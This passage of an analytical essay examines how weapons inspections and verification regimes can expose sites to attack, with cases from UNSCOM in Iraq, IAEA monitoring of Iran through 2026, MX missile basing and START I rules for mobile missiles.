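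Some of the information useful for targeting came from ordinary monitoring rather than espionage. UNSCOM's cameras monitored all the suspected missile plants on the target list, and its inspectors had catalogued machines inside them that Iraq could not easily replace. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, would bomb only sites identified with high confidence. The plants that Iraq had opened to monitoring met this standard, while suspected stores of chemical or biological weapons did not. Better rules against spying would not have protected the missile plants, because inspectors needed the same information to monitor them.

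There is less evidence that the inspections made the attack more likely. Arkin writes that having so much information helped persuade officials that bombing Saddam's security apparatus might weaken his hold on power. But the United States had already come close to attacking in November, and Iraq's obstruction gave it a reason to attack however much it knew about possible targets. The information probably affected the choice of targets more than the decision to bomb.

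The attack did not remove Saddam from power. American commanders estimated that it had delayed Iraq's missile programme by one to two years. According to Conversino, the Survey Group later found that missile work sped up once the inspectors had gone. Former Iraqi officials told the group they had been satisfied with the result because they preferred sanctions without inspections to sanctions with them.

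### Four years without inspectors

UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. The press reports about spying cannot have caused Iraq's break with UNSCOM, because they appeared in 1999, after Iraq had stopped inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. But Iraq's intelligence services had already obtained faxes that the inspectors thought were secure, and by early 1998 they had learned of UNSCOM's cooperation with Israel.

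Iraqi records captured in 2003 suggest that sanctions mattered more than the spying in Iraq's decision to stop cooperating with inspectors. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based partly on recordings of Saddam's meetings, traces his growing conviction that compliance would never bring sanctions relief. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said she did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers more than once that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The spying gave Iraq a better argument for ending cooperation, but Iraq already had reason to do so. The main effect of the spying came later, when its disclosure strengthened calls to abolish UNSCOM.

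By then, UNSCOM had done most of what the Security Council had set it up to do. In March 1999, a UN panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated" (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work. But the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) reached a similar view and added that none of Iraq's main biological weapons plants was operating. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found no large stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons itself, but under pressure from the inspections, and the monitoring made rebuilding much riskier.

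When the inspectors left Iraq, they still could not account for many items, including nearly 32,000 chemical munitions and 4,000 tons of ingredients for chemical weapons. Gaps in Iraq's records did not prove that it had a hidden stockpile, but without inspectors there was little new evidence to show whether one existed. A CIA review of the prewar intelligence found that analysts had relied heavily on information acquired before late 1998.

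The loss of inspections explains only part of the error. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), American intelligence before 2002 had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. Some of that overestimate probably dates from the years when inspectors were still in Iraq. The CIA later concluded that Iraq's disclosures after Kamel's defection in 1995 were largely a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time they convinced analysts that Iraq was good at hiding things and would admit only what others had already found. An internal CIA review from 2006, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), faulted analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

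People who knew the inspections well made the same mistake. Duelfer, who had spent years at UNSCOM, argued before the war that the weapons were fundamentally important to Baghdad and that new inspections were bound to fail. He later led the Survey Group, whose 2004 report established that the stockpiles were gone.

### Why Saddam obstructed the inspectors

The most widely accepted explanation for why Iraq would obstruct inspections if it had disarmed is "deterrence by doubt", the idea that Saddam wanted his enemies to suspect he still had the weapons. In one version, carried by CBS News, he hid his disarmament from Iran but expected the CIA to discover it and Washington to lift the sanctions. Saddam did value such weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the Survey Group's report, records that he believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that his arsenal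 had deterred the coalition from going further in 1991.

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz disagrees. He thinks Iraq obstructed the inspectors in the late 1990s to protect the organisations that kept Saddam safe. UNSCOM was trying to map the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, and Saddam had good reason to fear that others might get this information, because the CIA was supporting Iraqis who hoped to overthrow him. Koblentz argues that American officials failed to see how much this fear shaped Iraq's behaviour, and that this failure helped lead to the 2003 invasion.

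Koblentz's account fits the timing better. The disputes over Saddam's palaces and guards grew after 1995, when Iraq had mostly stopped major concealment but UNSCOM was investigating the guards more closely. The CIA later judged that Iraqi leaders had taken this investigation as proof that disarmament was a pretext for removing them. The bluffing theory is hard to reconcile with the documents Iraq handed over in 1995 and its repeated efforts to have the inspectors declare it free of banned weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence for the theory in the captured records.

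But Koblentz's explanation applies mainly to the later years. In 1991, Iraq was hiding real weapons and equipment. After that, *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues, Iraqi leaders withheld information because they expected each admission to bring more punishment. It finds evidence of fear for the regime mostly in the late 1990s, especially after 1998. This fear and the leaders' despair over sanctions would have reinforced each other, since both rested on the belief that Washington wanted Saddam gone whatever he did. Neither motive rules out that Saddam was also somewhat pleased that Iran remained unsure about Iraq's weapons.

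### Sensors, misuse or regime change?

If Gellman's sources were right, American technicians misused a camera relay system that Iraq had accepted for another purpose. Joint inspection of equipment might not prevent such misuse. By Ekeus's account, Iraqi technicians had already had plenty of chances to examine the relays. If the antennas were there, the Iraqis either failed to find them or found them and kept quiet.

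The problem with Shake the Tree is harder to fix. A recorded conversation between two guards about moving a box of documents could reveal both a breach of the UN resolutions and how Saddam's security worked, so no filter could have removed all the dangerous information and kept the useful part. UNSCOM could have insisted on keeping the recordings to itself, but it lacked the people and computers to process them, so it depended on a government that had its own plans for Iraq.

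Those plans probably did more damage to the inspections than the antennas did. In October 1998, Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it US policy to seek Saddam's overthrow. A government with that aim could use almost anything it learned about his guards, even if an honest inspector had collected it. It also had little to offer Saddam in return for cooperation. Without any spying, Iraq would probably still have stopped the inspections, and the bombing would have relied on somewhat poorer information. But Iraq had helped bring about the US policy by lying for years to inspectors who were at first looking for real weapons.

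When reporters asked State Department spokesman James Rubin whether spying through UNSCOM would harm arms control elsewhere, he replied that Iraq was unique because other arrangements are voluntary. That difference is a reason to be careful about generalising from Iraq, but governments that are free to refuse inspectors can also cite Iraq as grounds for refusing them. Butler, Ekeus and Annan worried that the allegations would make future agreements harder to verify.

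The Amorim panel tried to prevent a repetition by recommending that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments, and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's resolutions. In December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Its chairman, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors. The rule made it harder for a government to use inspectors to collect intelligence, but it could also make governments less willing to share their own. Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, had told Weiner that secret intelligence would not work if every member state could see it.

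Staffing rules for inspections could not oblige the United States to lift sanctions or accept Saddam remaining in power. UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, when an American invasion was already a serious possibility, and left in March 2003, shortly before the invasion began.

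## Iran, 2021–2026: monitoring a nuclear programme under attack

Unlike Iraq, where the Security Council imposed inspectors after a war, Iran accepted them as a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that took effect in 1974. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, two days after inspectors had last visited the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, and the United States later joined in. Iranian officials accuse the agency of helping the attackers and have kept its inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since.

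### What the agency recorded

Nuclear safeguards work like an audit. Iran reports how much nuclear material it has and supplies the design of each facility, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit to check these reports. Between visits, cameras watch the equipment and seals show whether anyone has opened or moved it. If the record has no gaps, the IAEA says it has "continuity of knowledge". The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists 22 nuclear facilities that Iran has declared, by name and city, and one smaller location in Tehran.

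The 2015 nuclear deal also let the agency monitor the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran began abandoning its commitments a year later and dropped the last of them on 23 February 2021. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites. Some of the agency's cameras stayed in place.

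The site designs are probably the most useful of these records for choosing where to aim a bomb, since underground halls can't be moved. Knowing which tunnel holds the enriched uranium would also help an attacker, but only until Iran moves it. The uranium accounts show how close Iran is to having material for a weapon, so they are more useful for deciding whether and when to attack than where to aim. Some of this information is public. The agency's quarterly reports name the enrichment plants, count their centrifuges and give the enrichment levels, and its 35-country Board of Governors has often released them within about a week.

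### The cameras at Karaj

In June 2021, an attack, reportedly by drone, hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel. The attack destroyed one IAEA camera and heavily damaged another, according to the Times of Israel's *IAEA says its equipment in Iran was damaged in blast*. Iran removed the cameras and for months refused to let the agency install new ones.

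Iranian officials at first said security forces had foiled the attack, but their account changed. In October, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the attackers had deliberately targeted the cameras, and hinted that Israel wanted to damage Iran's relations with the agency (Israel Hayom, *Iran blames Israel for terrorist attack on Kharaj city centrifuge parts plant*, 2021). By November, Iran had told the agency that it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras to launch the attack. AFP's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021) reported the agency's reply that its director general, Rafael Grossi, "categorically rejects" the idea.

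Iran and the IAEA reached a settlement on 15 December. Masterson (2022), in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, reported that it allowed the agency to install four new cameras at Karaj. The agency also agreed to let Iranian security officials analyse a sample camera while inspectors watched. The two sides still disagreed about the old footage. Grossi doubted that it had vanished, while an Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the camera's memory.

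By April 2022, Iran had moved equipment from Karaj to a new workshop at Natanz. It let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put cameras there but refused to release the footage until the 2015 deal was back in force. In June 2022, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency will never be able to reconstruct its record of how many centrifuges Iran has made.

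### The attacks of June 2025

On 31 May 2025, Grossi reported that Iran had still not resolved questions about nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. On 12 June, the Board found that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June.

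Israel attacked on 13 June, so the inspection never took place. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi maintains that nothing in the NPT safeguards agreement allows Iran to suspend it.

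### Attempts to bring the inspectors back

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Inspectors visited several undamaged sites that autumn but none of the damaged ones. When the Board passed another resolution on 20 November, Iran ended the Cairo agreement and blamed the resolution. The resolution probably mattered less than Iran suggested. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out.

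In February 2026, Iran told the agency in writing that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. By the end of the month, inspectors had visited every undamaged declared facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material in it. Satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the tunnels, but Iran did not let it in.

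Meanwhile, American and Iranian negotiators were holding indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi advising on verification. They met on 26 February, and the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), satellite images from the following weeks showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

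On 17 June, Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that set out principles for ending the war. Under the memorandum, a final agreement was to settle what happened to Iran's enriched uranium, including by diluting it inside Iran under the agency's supervision, according to a Persian text of the agency's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). Grossi announced that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. On 8 July, Trump declared the memorandum over, and the visits did not take place. In September, the Board asked Grossi to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council.

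At the end of November 2026, inspectors still had access only to Bushehr, and Iranian officials had named several conditions for their return to other sites. In August, Eslami asked for an agreed protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to an Iranian state report, Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). On 15 November, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said the war had to end for good and Iran's demands had to be met first. Two weeks later, Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks (Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026)).

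The agency could negotiate a protocol but has no power to end the war. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that American and Iranian forces were still attacking each other in mid-November. Grossi has proposed returning in stages, starting with technical talks, and has suggested reworking the Cairo agreement.

### Three Iranian accusations

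The first accusation is that the agency's cameras or inspectors aided sabotage. At Karaj, Iran said it was investigating this possibility but did not claim to have confirmed it. The cameras stored their pictures on memory cards, so an outsider could have used them only by obtaining the cards or tampering with the equipment. The allegations about hidden antennas in Iraq gave Iranian officials a fair reason to check. But after the agency offered Iran a camera to examine, Iran let it install more of them at Natanz, which Iran probably would not have done if it had found a spying device. Eslami's claim that the attackers targeted the cameras also fits poorly with the idea that the cameras were helping them.

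Iranian officials have also claimed that confidential agency documents reached Israel. They base this largely on Israeli papers that Iran's intelligence services said in 2025 they had obtained. Judging the claim requires knowing whether the papers are genuine and whether the information in them could have come only from the agency. Israel receives much of the agency's information legitimately, because the agency sends its confidential reports on Iran to member states, including Israel. News agencies often see these reports the same day. The agency guards site drawings and other technical files more closely, and a leak of those would be far more serious.

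The third accusation is that the agency's findings provided a pretext for the attack. Israel attacked the day after the Board's resolution, which is suggestive, but it could not have prepared a 12-day air campaign overnight. The United States and Britain had likewise ordered the 1998 attack on Iraq before Butler delivered his report. The resolution may have made the bombing easier to defend without causing it. The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate and that the agency could not rule out diversion, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

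Grossi has answered part of this charge. In an October 2026 letter, according to Tabnak's text, he told Iran that the resolutions concerned possible undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020 and that Iran had not explained. He said they did not reopen questions dealt with in the agency's 2015 report. On the first day of the bombing, he told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. If he had softened his findings to deny Israel a pretext, other governments would have had less reason to believe him when he reported that a country was complying.

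Gharibabadi has since raised a more credible concern. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he said the agency probably wanted to inspect the bombed sites to see how well American weapons had worked. There is no evidence that this is the agency's motive, but an honest inspection would still give the United States that information, for example by reporting that a hall at Fordow was intact.

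In November 2025, the Board asked Grossi to report to it and the Security Council on the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium stock. The United States, which had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, sits on both bodies, so it would learn where the uranium was if Iran answered in full. Vaynman considers this form of the trade-off impossible to fix. Inspectors could report the amount and keep the exact location confidential, but Iran would have to trust them to do so.

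### The uranium nobody can account for

The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest from how the plants had been running. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent enriched, and enriching uranium to 60 percent takes most of the work needed to reach that level. The agency believes this stock could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Iran had another 184.1 kilograms enriched to as much as 20 percent, the level at which the agency's definition of highly enriched uranium begins.

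The agency aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of such material within a month. By the end of November 2026, it had been unable to check the stock for more than 17 months and could not say how large the stock was or where it was. Iran had also kept the agency out of the centrifuge workshops since February 2021. Each gap makes the other more serious, because a country with hidden centrifuges and a hidden stock of 60 percent enriched uranium would need only a small plant to enrich the uranium to weapons grade.

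The fourth enrichment plant adds to the uncertainty because the IAEA has never seen it and does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any uranium. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted a confidential report in which the agency said it was increasingly concerned about the plant.

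None of this shows that Iran is making a bomb. In late October, Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. But he was relying largely on satellite images, which can't show what is happening in a tunnel.

This uncertainty can feed an argument for further strikes, because a government that cannot rule out a secret bomb programme may decide that waiting is too dangerous. The public record supports only part of this reasoning. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany described the unverified stock as a concern for every member of the Board, but asked for inspections. Iran complained in the same month that Trump was openly threatening its nuclear sites. It is reasonable to think the missing uranium lies behind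 those threats, but this is an inference.

Uncertainty also gives a government one reason not to attack, because it can't be confident of destroying uranium it can't find. Iran might therefore see some safety in keeping the uranium's location secret. But secrecy would be a large risk, since Iran's enemies may assume the worst, as American analysts did about Iraq after the inspectors left.

### Did monitoring bring on the attack?

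If monitoring had drawn the attack, one might expect the bombs to have fallen mainly on sites that inspectors were visiting. The agency's reports make it possible to compare the sites that were bombed with those that were being inspected.

| Site | Monitoring just before June 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Regular inspections, the last on 27 May, 10 June and 11 June | Hit |
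| Four uranium conversion and fuel plants at Isfahan | Under safeguards | Hit |
| Khondab research reactor, under construction | Last visit on 14 May | Hit |
| Fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June, never inspected | Hit, according to Iran |
| Centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan | No verification since February 2021 | Hit |
| Heavy water plant at Khondab | No verification since February 2021 | Hit |
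| 13 other declared facilities | Under safeguards | Not hit |

Israel and the United States hit both monitored and unmonitored sites, and left alone 13 other facilities that Iran had declared. The targets all had a role in producing or processing uranium, or in the heavy water programme, which could have given Iran a route to plutonium. The attackers seem to have chosen the sites for these functions, and the agency's access made no visible difference.

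The attackers also had other ways of finding Iran's nuclear sites. American and allied intelligence services knew about Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. Whoever attacked the Karaj workshop in 2021 already knew where it was. In 2018, Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents out of Iran. Most of the documents concerned earlier weapons research, so they did not provide a list of targets for 2025, but the theft shows how much Israel could learn without help from inspectors.

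The comparison can't show whether information from the agency made the bombing more accurate. The agency had once monitored three of the bombed workshops, and when Israel hit the one at Isfahan, Grossi said, "We know this facility well" (IAEA, *Update on Developments in Iran (2)*, 2025). Details that inspectors had recorded years earlier could still have been useful, but showing that they were used would require evidence that they had reached the attackers, and Iran's three accusations don't provide it.

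The evidence that openness did not protect Iran is stronger. Inspectors were inside Fordow three days before the war began, and they had measured nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. Israel and the United States attacked anyway. The IAEA's member states have declared that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, but the IAEA can't enforce that.

But Iran had not been fully open. It had shut the agency out of its workshops, left questions about undeclared material unanswered, and enriched uranium to 60 percent, which no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has done. The attack therefore can't show whether full cooperation would have kept Iran safe.

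Keeping inspectors out did not protect Iran either. Israel bombed the centrifuge workshops after Iran had kept them closed to the agency for four years. Natanz had been closed to inspectors for eight months when the United States and Israel struck it again in 2026. Other governments may still conclude that inspections aren't worth accepting, because they expose a country's facilities and don't oblige anyone not to attack them. Only the states that might attack can promise not to. The memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 was a step towards such a promise, but he declared it over after three weeks.

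## When counting missiles makes them easier to destroy

Iran could not move its enrichment halls, and its enemies knew where most of them were. Nuclear missiles on trucks and in submarines can move. The argument that monitoring endangers them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack only if some of the victim's weapons would survive it.
2. Some weapons survive because the attacker can't find them.
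3. To check a limit on weapons, the other side has to learn something about where they are.
4. Checking a limit can therefore make a first strike more attractive.

Scholars disagree about how much has to survive. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) describes a split between optimists, who think even a small chance of retaliation would deter most leaders, and pessimists, who want retaliation to be certain because deterrence also has to work on a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Nearly all nuclear-armed states have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a rival can know that a country has 200 missiles without knowing where each one is. Much of the history of this problem consists of attempts to count missiles without revealing their locations.

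### The surprise attack conference of 1958

In the 1950s, Western governments hoped that inspection would prevent surprise attacks. If each side could watch the other's forces closely enough, neither could strike without warning. Experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva on 10 November 1958 to discuss the idea. They could not agree on an agenda and adjourned on 18 December without setting a date to resume.

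The American government already doubted that inspection alone would do much good. In August, the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) had reported that observation gave very inadequate protection against a massive attack, especially one by missiles. Missiles left little time for warning, and the signs of a coming attack would become harder to read. The group thought limits on forces would help more, but that each country's safety would still depend heavily on how well its retaliatory forces could survive. It also warned that inspectors might learn too much.

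Moscow likewise held that measures against surprise attack were useless without steps towards disarmament, according to a Soviet text recorded by the CIA (1958). But the two sides suspected each other's motives. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, quoted the chief Soviet delegate, Vassily Kuznetsov, in *Conference at Geneva* (1958) as saying that the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack". He said Western governments wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information. This was propaganda, but it had some basis. The secret American report listed better information about the Soviet Union as one benefit of inspection, and expected the United States to gain more than the Soviet Union from equal access, though it does not show that Washington wanted the information for an attack.

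The talks failed, but they helped change how people thought about arms control. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, wrote that the attention to surprise attack had led people to think an agreement should make retaliatory forces more secure. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book from the same year, Schelling (1980) explained why inspection might make them less secure. He expected missiles to become so accurate that concrete could not protect a target at a reasonable cost. Countries would then have to move and hide their weapons, and an inspector who kept them under constant surveillance would always know where to aim.

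Inspection could also reveal the best moment to attack. Hurricane winds had once immobilised much of the American B-36 bomber force. Schelling pointed out that it was fairly harmless for Moscow to know such things could happen, but very dangerous for it to know that one had just happened and that the bombers would be out of action for days.

Schelling also showed that counting errors matter more when forces are small. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A rival that hides 50 extra missiles therefore gains much more when both sides have few than when both have many. Low limits need more precise monitoring, which is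 likely to be more intrusive. Schelling considered the example too simple to justify an arms race, but he thought it showed that disarmament doesn't always make war less likely.

### Counting the MX without locating it

The United States tried to solve this problem when it designed a base for the MX, a 71-foot missile with ten warheads. American planners feared that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy missiles in ordinary silos. In 1979 the Carter administration chose to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. *MX Missile Basing*, an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, describes the plan. Each missile would share its own cluster of 23 shelters, about a mile apart, with 22 decoys. A large truck would go from shelter to shelter, dropping off or collecting either the missile or a decoy at each, so that nobody watching could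 tell which shelter held the missile.

An attacker would need 9,200 warheads to aim two at every shelter, but only 400 if it knew which shelters held the missiles. If each warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying a shelter and its contents, as the Office of Technology Assessment assumed, either attack would leave only four or five missiles. The office estimated that the Soviet Union could have 6,000 to 7,000 warheads available for such an attack by 1990, which was too few to target every shelter but far more than it would need if it knew where the missiles were.

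A partial leak would also have helped an attacker. A sensor buried in the road at the middle of a cluster might detect whether the missile had passed, revealing which half it was in. If this worked in every cluster, the attacker would need about 4,600 warheads instead of 9,200.

The missile was hard to hide because many physical signs could reveal its location, including its heat, magnetic field, radiation and the slight tilt its weight caused in the ground. The decoys had to weigh the same as the missile, and the empty shelters had to use as much electricity as the full ones. Crews had to do the same things in the same time at every shelter. The Office of Technology Assessment could not say whether this would work until engineers had tested full-scale equipment, and it warned that the United States might not notice if the Soviet Union discovered the missiles' positions.

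The Soviet Union needed a way to check the number of missiles, since 4,600 shelters could have held many more than 200. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the same study, explains that the SALT II treaty would have required the United States to deploy the MX in a way that national technical means could monitor. The two countries signed the treaty in 1979 but never ratified it.

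The design was meant to meet this requirement by making the missiles visible on their way in. Workers would assemble each missile outside the deployment area, take it to its cluster, and then close off the cluster with large earth barriers. They would have to remove a barrier to move the missile to another cluster or add a second one, and satellites could be expected to notice. Soviet analysts could therefore count one missile per cluster without learning which of the 23 shelters it was in.

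The Air Force also planned view ports in the shelters so that satellites could see inside. That view could have exposed the missile's position until the truck moved it again. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, concluded that the main method should already prevent the United States from adding missiles undetected, and that the ports appeared unnecessary.

Even so, the two governments disagreed about what the satellites would count. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* reports that Moscow regarded every shelter as a missile launcher, and SALT II banned new fixed launchers. Washington replied that a shelter could not launch anything without the equipment that travelled with the missile. According to the chapter, any future agreement covering such shelters was likely to need more detailed verification procedures than the two countries had ever negotiated.

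The shelters also depended on arms control. Hiding a missile among 23 shelters is useful only if the attacker doesn't have enough warheads to hit them all, and the plan for 4,600 shelters assumed that an agreement would limit Soviet warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that without such a limit, the United States would need about 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. Letting satellites count the missiles created some risk of exposing them, but counting was necessary for an agreement that would make hiding them effective.

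Nobody found out whether the system would have worked. Zwart (2012) attributes the plan's failure to rivalries between the military services, competition for money and a struggle between the Reagan administration and its opponents in Congress. The plan shrank to 50 missiles in existing silos, which were vulnerable to attack.

### Mobile missiles under START I

The Soviet Union deployed mobile missiles on trucks and trains. START I, which it signed with the United States in 1991, limited where they could be in normal times. Launchers on trucks had to stay in small declared areas around their garrisons, except during exercises and other permitted movements. Each country had to notify the other of certain movements, and could ask the other to display its launchers in the open so that satellites could count them. In a crisis, each country could disperse its launchers.

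These rules resembled Schelling's suggestion that if observers can't follow weapons everywhere, an agreement can have the weapons assemble where observers can see them more easily. Assembling the launchers gave the other side a reliable count and a location that would become useless once the launchers left. But many launchers spent most of their time close together at known locations. An attack without a preceding crisis could have hit them there, although a government worried about such an attack could keep some launchers out on exercises.

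Spare missiles posed a separate problem because a crew might load one onto a launcher that had already fired. An article-by-article legal analysis of the treaty, *START I*, notes that it set out detailed procedures for eliminating missiles built for mobile launchers. The treaty set out no such procedures for other long-range missiles because it did not limit how many of those a country could keep in storage.

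The START inspection rules also treated fixed and mobile missiles differently. Under *Annex 1*, inspectors checking a silo declared empty could use a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that they were at the right one. This revealed nothing, since silos do not move. No more than four inspectors could enter a shelter containing a mobile launcher.

Another way to count mobile missiles was to tag each permitted one. If the tags were hard to copy and the owner received only as many as the treaty allowed, a single missile without a tag would prove a violation. Inspectors could check a few missiles at random without needing to know where all of them were.

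The objection was that an electronic tag might also work as a tracking device. A tag that sent out a signal, or answered one from a distance, could reveal a missile's position while its owner was trying to hide it. The owner could take a sample apart, but would still have to trust that the other tags were the same. The alleged hidden antennas in Iraq's camera relays would be the same kind of misuse. A serial number or a patch of paint with a unique pattern avoids this danger because someone has to stand next to the missile to read it. START I used identifying numbers that inspectors read on site, which was less convenient than remote checking but also less risky.

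### Fewer weapons and better sensors

Lieber and Press, who consider deep nuclear cuts dangerous, have modeled an American first strike on Russia. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they recall using Cold War methods ten years earlier and finding that such a strike could destroy even Russia's large arsenal. They attribute this vulnerability to better guidance, better reconnaissance and the smaller number of targets left after the Cold War.

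Press gives a newer example of the effect of accuracy, in which two 335-kiloton warheads from an American Minuteman III missile are aimed at a Russian silo that can withstand a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. In 1985, half of such warheads would have landed within 183 metres of the target, and the pair would have had about a 79 percent chance of destroying the silo. Half would now land within about 120 metres, which raises the chance to about 96 percent.

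The table extends the calculation to a whole force to show why numbers matter. It is based on the assumption that the attacker has two warheads for every silo and that each silo's fate is independent of the others.

| Silos attacked | Expected survivors, 1985 accuracy | Expected survivors, current accuracy | Chance that none survives, current accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 63 | 12 | Almost zero |
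| 100 | 21 | 4 | 2% |
| 50 | 10 to 11 | 2 | 13% |
| 10 | 2 | Fewer than 1 | 66% |

An attack on 300 silos would almost certainly leave some missiles to retaliate with, while an attack on 10 would more likely than not destroy them all. But the table doesn't account for cuts to the attacker's own arsenal. If both sides cut their weapons equally, a first strike can become harder because the attacker needs about two warheads for each silo. Press accepts that this was true during the Cold War but thinks it is less true now, because accurate conventional weapons, which nuclear treaties don't limit, are becoming able to destroy some of the same targets.

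How soon that will happen is uncertain. In 2016, Lieber and Press argued against relying on conventional weapons for such attacks. The largest American conventional bomb designed to destroy buried targets had a yield of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon, and a conventional bomb had to hit its target directly. By 2023, Press expected that attackers would soon be able to use mostly conventional weapons. If the earlier assessment is still roughly right, equal nuclear cuts remain safer than Press suggests.

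The two sides also have reason to respond to the danger of small arsenals in conflicting ways. Lieber and Press (2017) recommend in *The New Era of Counterforce* that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its nuclear arsenal. But they acknowledged in 2016 that American efforts to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces threaten those countries. If Russia and China respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch them sooner, the United States may end up no safer.

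### Can an attacker find the missiles that move?

Satellites located the silos long ago, so none of these calculations depends on finding them. Mobile missiles are harder to attack because an attacker has to find nearly all of them at about the same time and track them until its weapons arrive.

Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, considered whether satellites and AI together could do this. By then, the company Planet Labs was photographing the Earth's entire landmass every day, in enough detail to show objects a few metres across. Capella Space planned radar satellites that would return every hour and could take images through cloud. Neither would be enough, because a missile truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres an hour after a satellite passed, though in practice it would probably be near a road. Tracking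 it would require almost continuous coverage and AI that could search the images nearly as fast as they arrived. Chyba thought such a system was possible within 20 years.

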